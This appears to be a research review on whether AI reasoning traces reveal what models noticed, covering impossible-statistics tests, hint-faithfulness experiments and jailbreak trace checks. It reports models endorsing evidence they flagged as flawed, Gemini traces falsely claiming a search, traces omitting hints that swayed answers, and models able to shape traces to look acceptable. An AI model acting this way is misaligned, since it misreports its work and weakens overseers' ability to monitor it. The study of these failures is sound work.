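Thinking might help a model spot bad evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this with workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model read the chat and gave its own estimate. In the main comparison, one analyst disagreed with everyone else and supported their claim with either valid or impossible statistics.

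In one case, the analyst put retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, based on 2,400 accounts. With that many accounts, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, but this one is 0.06 points wide. To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers calculated

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the other sources. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In this case, the others averaged about 82% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52 to 55%. Taking 55% gives (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.82, so the model moved most of the way to the analyst's figure.

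Four hybrid models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3-32B) took the test with thinking on and with it off. In both modes, each model's average score with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of its average with valid ones. The gap was larger in a separate experiment with thinking on, where Sonnet scored 0.64 with impossible statistics and 0.72 with valid ones.

Thinking changed how strongly a well-presented claim influenced some models. A plausible method with valid statistics raised Qwen's score over a bare claim by 0.24 with thinking on and 0.11 with it off. Thinking made only a small difference for the Claude models, and the effect was slightly reversed for Haiku.

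When the researchers asked for a statistical review of the analyst's claim alone, all six models in the wider study identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. This test was easier because the researchers told the models to look for errors. The models also criticised every valid claim. Some other flaws were harder to detect, and the models caught an impossible *p*-value in the marketing example at most 23% of the time.

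In the chats about customer retention, by contrast, the models questioned the impossible statistics in only 12 to 29% of their traces. Sonnet questioned them most often but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

Telling the models to check the statistics for consistency helped some of them. The researchers conclude that no instruction made the models selectively distrust bad statistics, because trust in valid ones fell too. However, Opus was somewhat selective, since the instruction lowered its score by 0.24 with impossible statistics and by only 0.05 with valid ones.

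### What a trace can prove

Sonnet's estimate alone would suggest that it had missed the impossible interval, but its trace showed that it had noticed the problem and followed the analyst anyway. The two failures may need different remedies, and a trace can help tell them apart. It can also show that a model guessed or was much less certain than its answer suggests.

The FlagEval team used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for such mismatches. On a set of word puzzles, the final answer differed from the trace's conclusion in 10.1% of cases for Qwen3-235B-A22B, 11.8% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and none for DeepSeek-R1. The trace and answer differed in certainty far more often, in 57.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 93.7% for Qwen3. Typically, the answer left out doubt expressed in the trace.

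A trace can also contain false claims about what the model did. The team found many in models' traces on ROME, its set of 281 new image questions in eight categories, including charts, spatial relations and guessing where a photograph was taken. Thinking raised accuracy modestly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.1% to 50.6%, and for Claude Sonnet 4, from 35.6% to 38.3%. Both scored slightly lower on spatial questions with thinking on, but the drops were within the normal variation between runs. GPT-5 improved from 41.8% at minimal effort to 58.2% at low effort, and gained little more at higher effort.

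On the location questions, 64.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking summaries included a claim that it had searched for the answer, although it had no search tool. Scoring only the final location would have missed these false claims.

A trace may also leave out what influenced the answer, since training usually rewards only the final answer. Researchers test for omissions by asking a model the same question with and without a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should include the hint.

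Anthropic's experiments in 2025 made this method well known. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints to earn rewards, the model acknowledged using them in its traces less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the method with 12 newer or comparable reasoning models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). By type of hint, the rate was lowest for appeals to consistency (35.5%) and next lowest for appeals to the user's opinion (53.9%).

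These rates do not show that traces have become more faithful since 2025, because most of the models are different and the rates depend on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Whether a tester reads the trace or the final answer matters even more. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that people who ask a multiple-choice question rarely want a list of everything that influenced the answer. Either way, a tester comparing the honesty of the two modes should compare the visible answers, because a direct answer has no separate trace in which to mention a hint.

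Reading traces is also an imperfect way to catch harmful answers. In the jailbreak tests by Zhao and colleagues, 8.5% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's replies had a safe trace but an unsafe answer, so someone who checked only the traces would have missed them. The same check would have raised false alarms about another 17.1%, which had an unsafe trace but a safe answer.

If developers reward traces that look acceptable during training, the model may learn to write such traces without changing its behaviour. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. That removes one source of distortion, but a model may still be able to control what it writes, and the better it is at this, the weaker the evidence a harmless-looking trace provides. Mythos 5.1 is one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling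 the contents of its thinking.

A mention of a problem in a reasoning trace is usually stronger evidence of what the model noticed than the absence of one. A model that writes that an interval is suspiciously narrow has noticed the problem, but if the trace doesn't mention it, the model may have missed it or left it out.

### Testing without the full trace

When a provider doesn't return a model's reasoning trace, outsiders can still measure what the model does, but they lose most of the evidence about why. Pradhan and Goley measured how far impossible statistics moved GPT-5.4's estimates, but left the model out of their trace analysis because the API did not return its reasoning. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the claim alone, it identified the impossible interval every time. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the experiment whether it also noticed the problem in the chats and ignored it.

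The FlagEval team had the same difficulty with images. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that compare several pictures, but it returned short answers and no trace, so the team could not examine how it reached them.

A summary of a reasoning trace gives a tester more to read but adds another possible source of error. In one FlagEval word puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary ended with a wrong solution and never mentioned the correct one, which the model gave in its reply. The model may have changed its answer after finishing its trace, or the summary may have left out the step where the model found the correct solution. Only the full trace could show which happened. The team counted mismatched answers in 14.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at these puzzles, but some of those mismatches may come from the summaries.

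Hint experiments also lose information when testers can't see the full trace. Testers can still see whether a hint changed the answer and whether the visible reply mentions it. If they have only a summary and it doesn't mention the hint, the model may never have written about the hint, or the summary may have left it out. If they have no trace, they can count thinking tokens and compare effort levels, but they can't measure how faithful the trace was.
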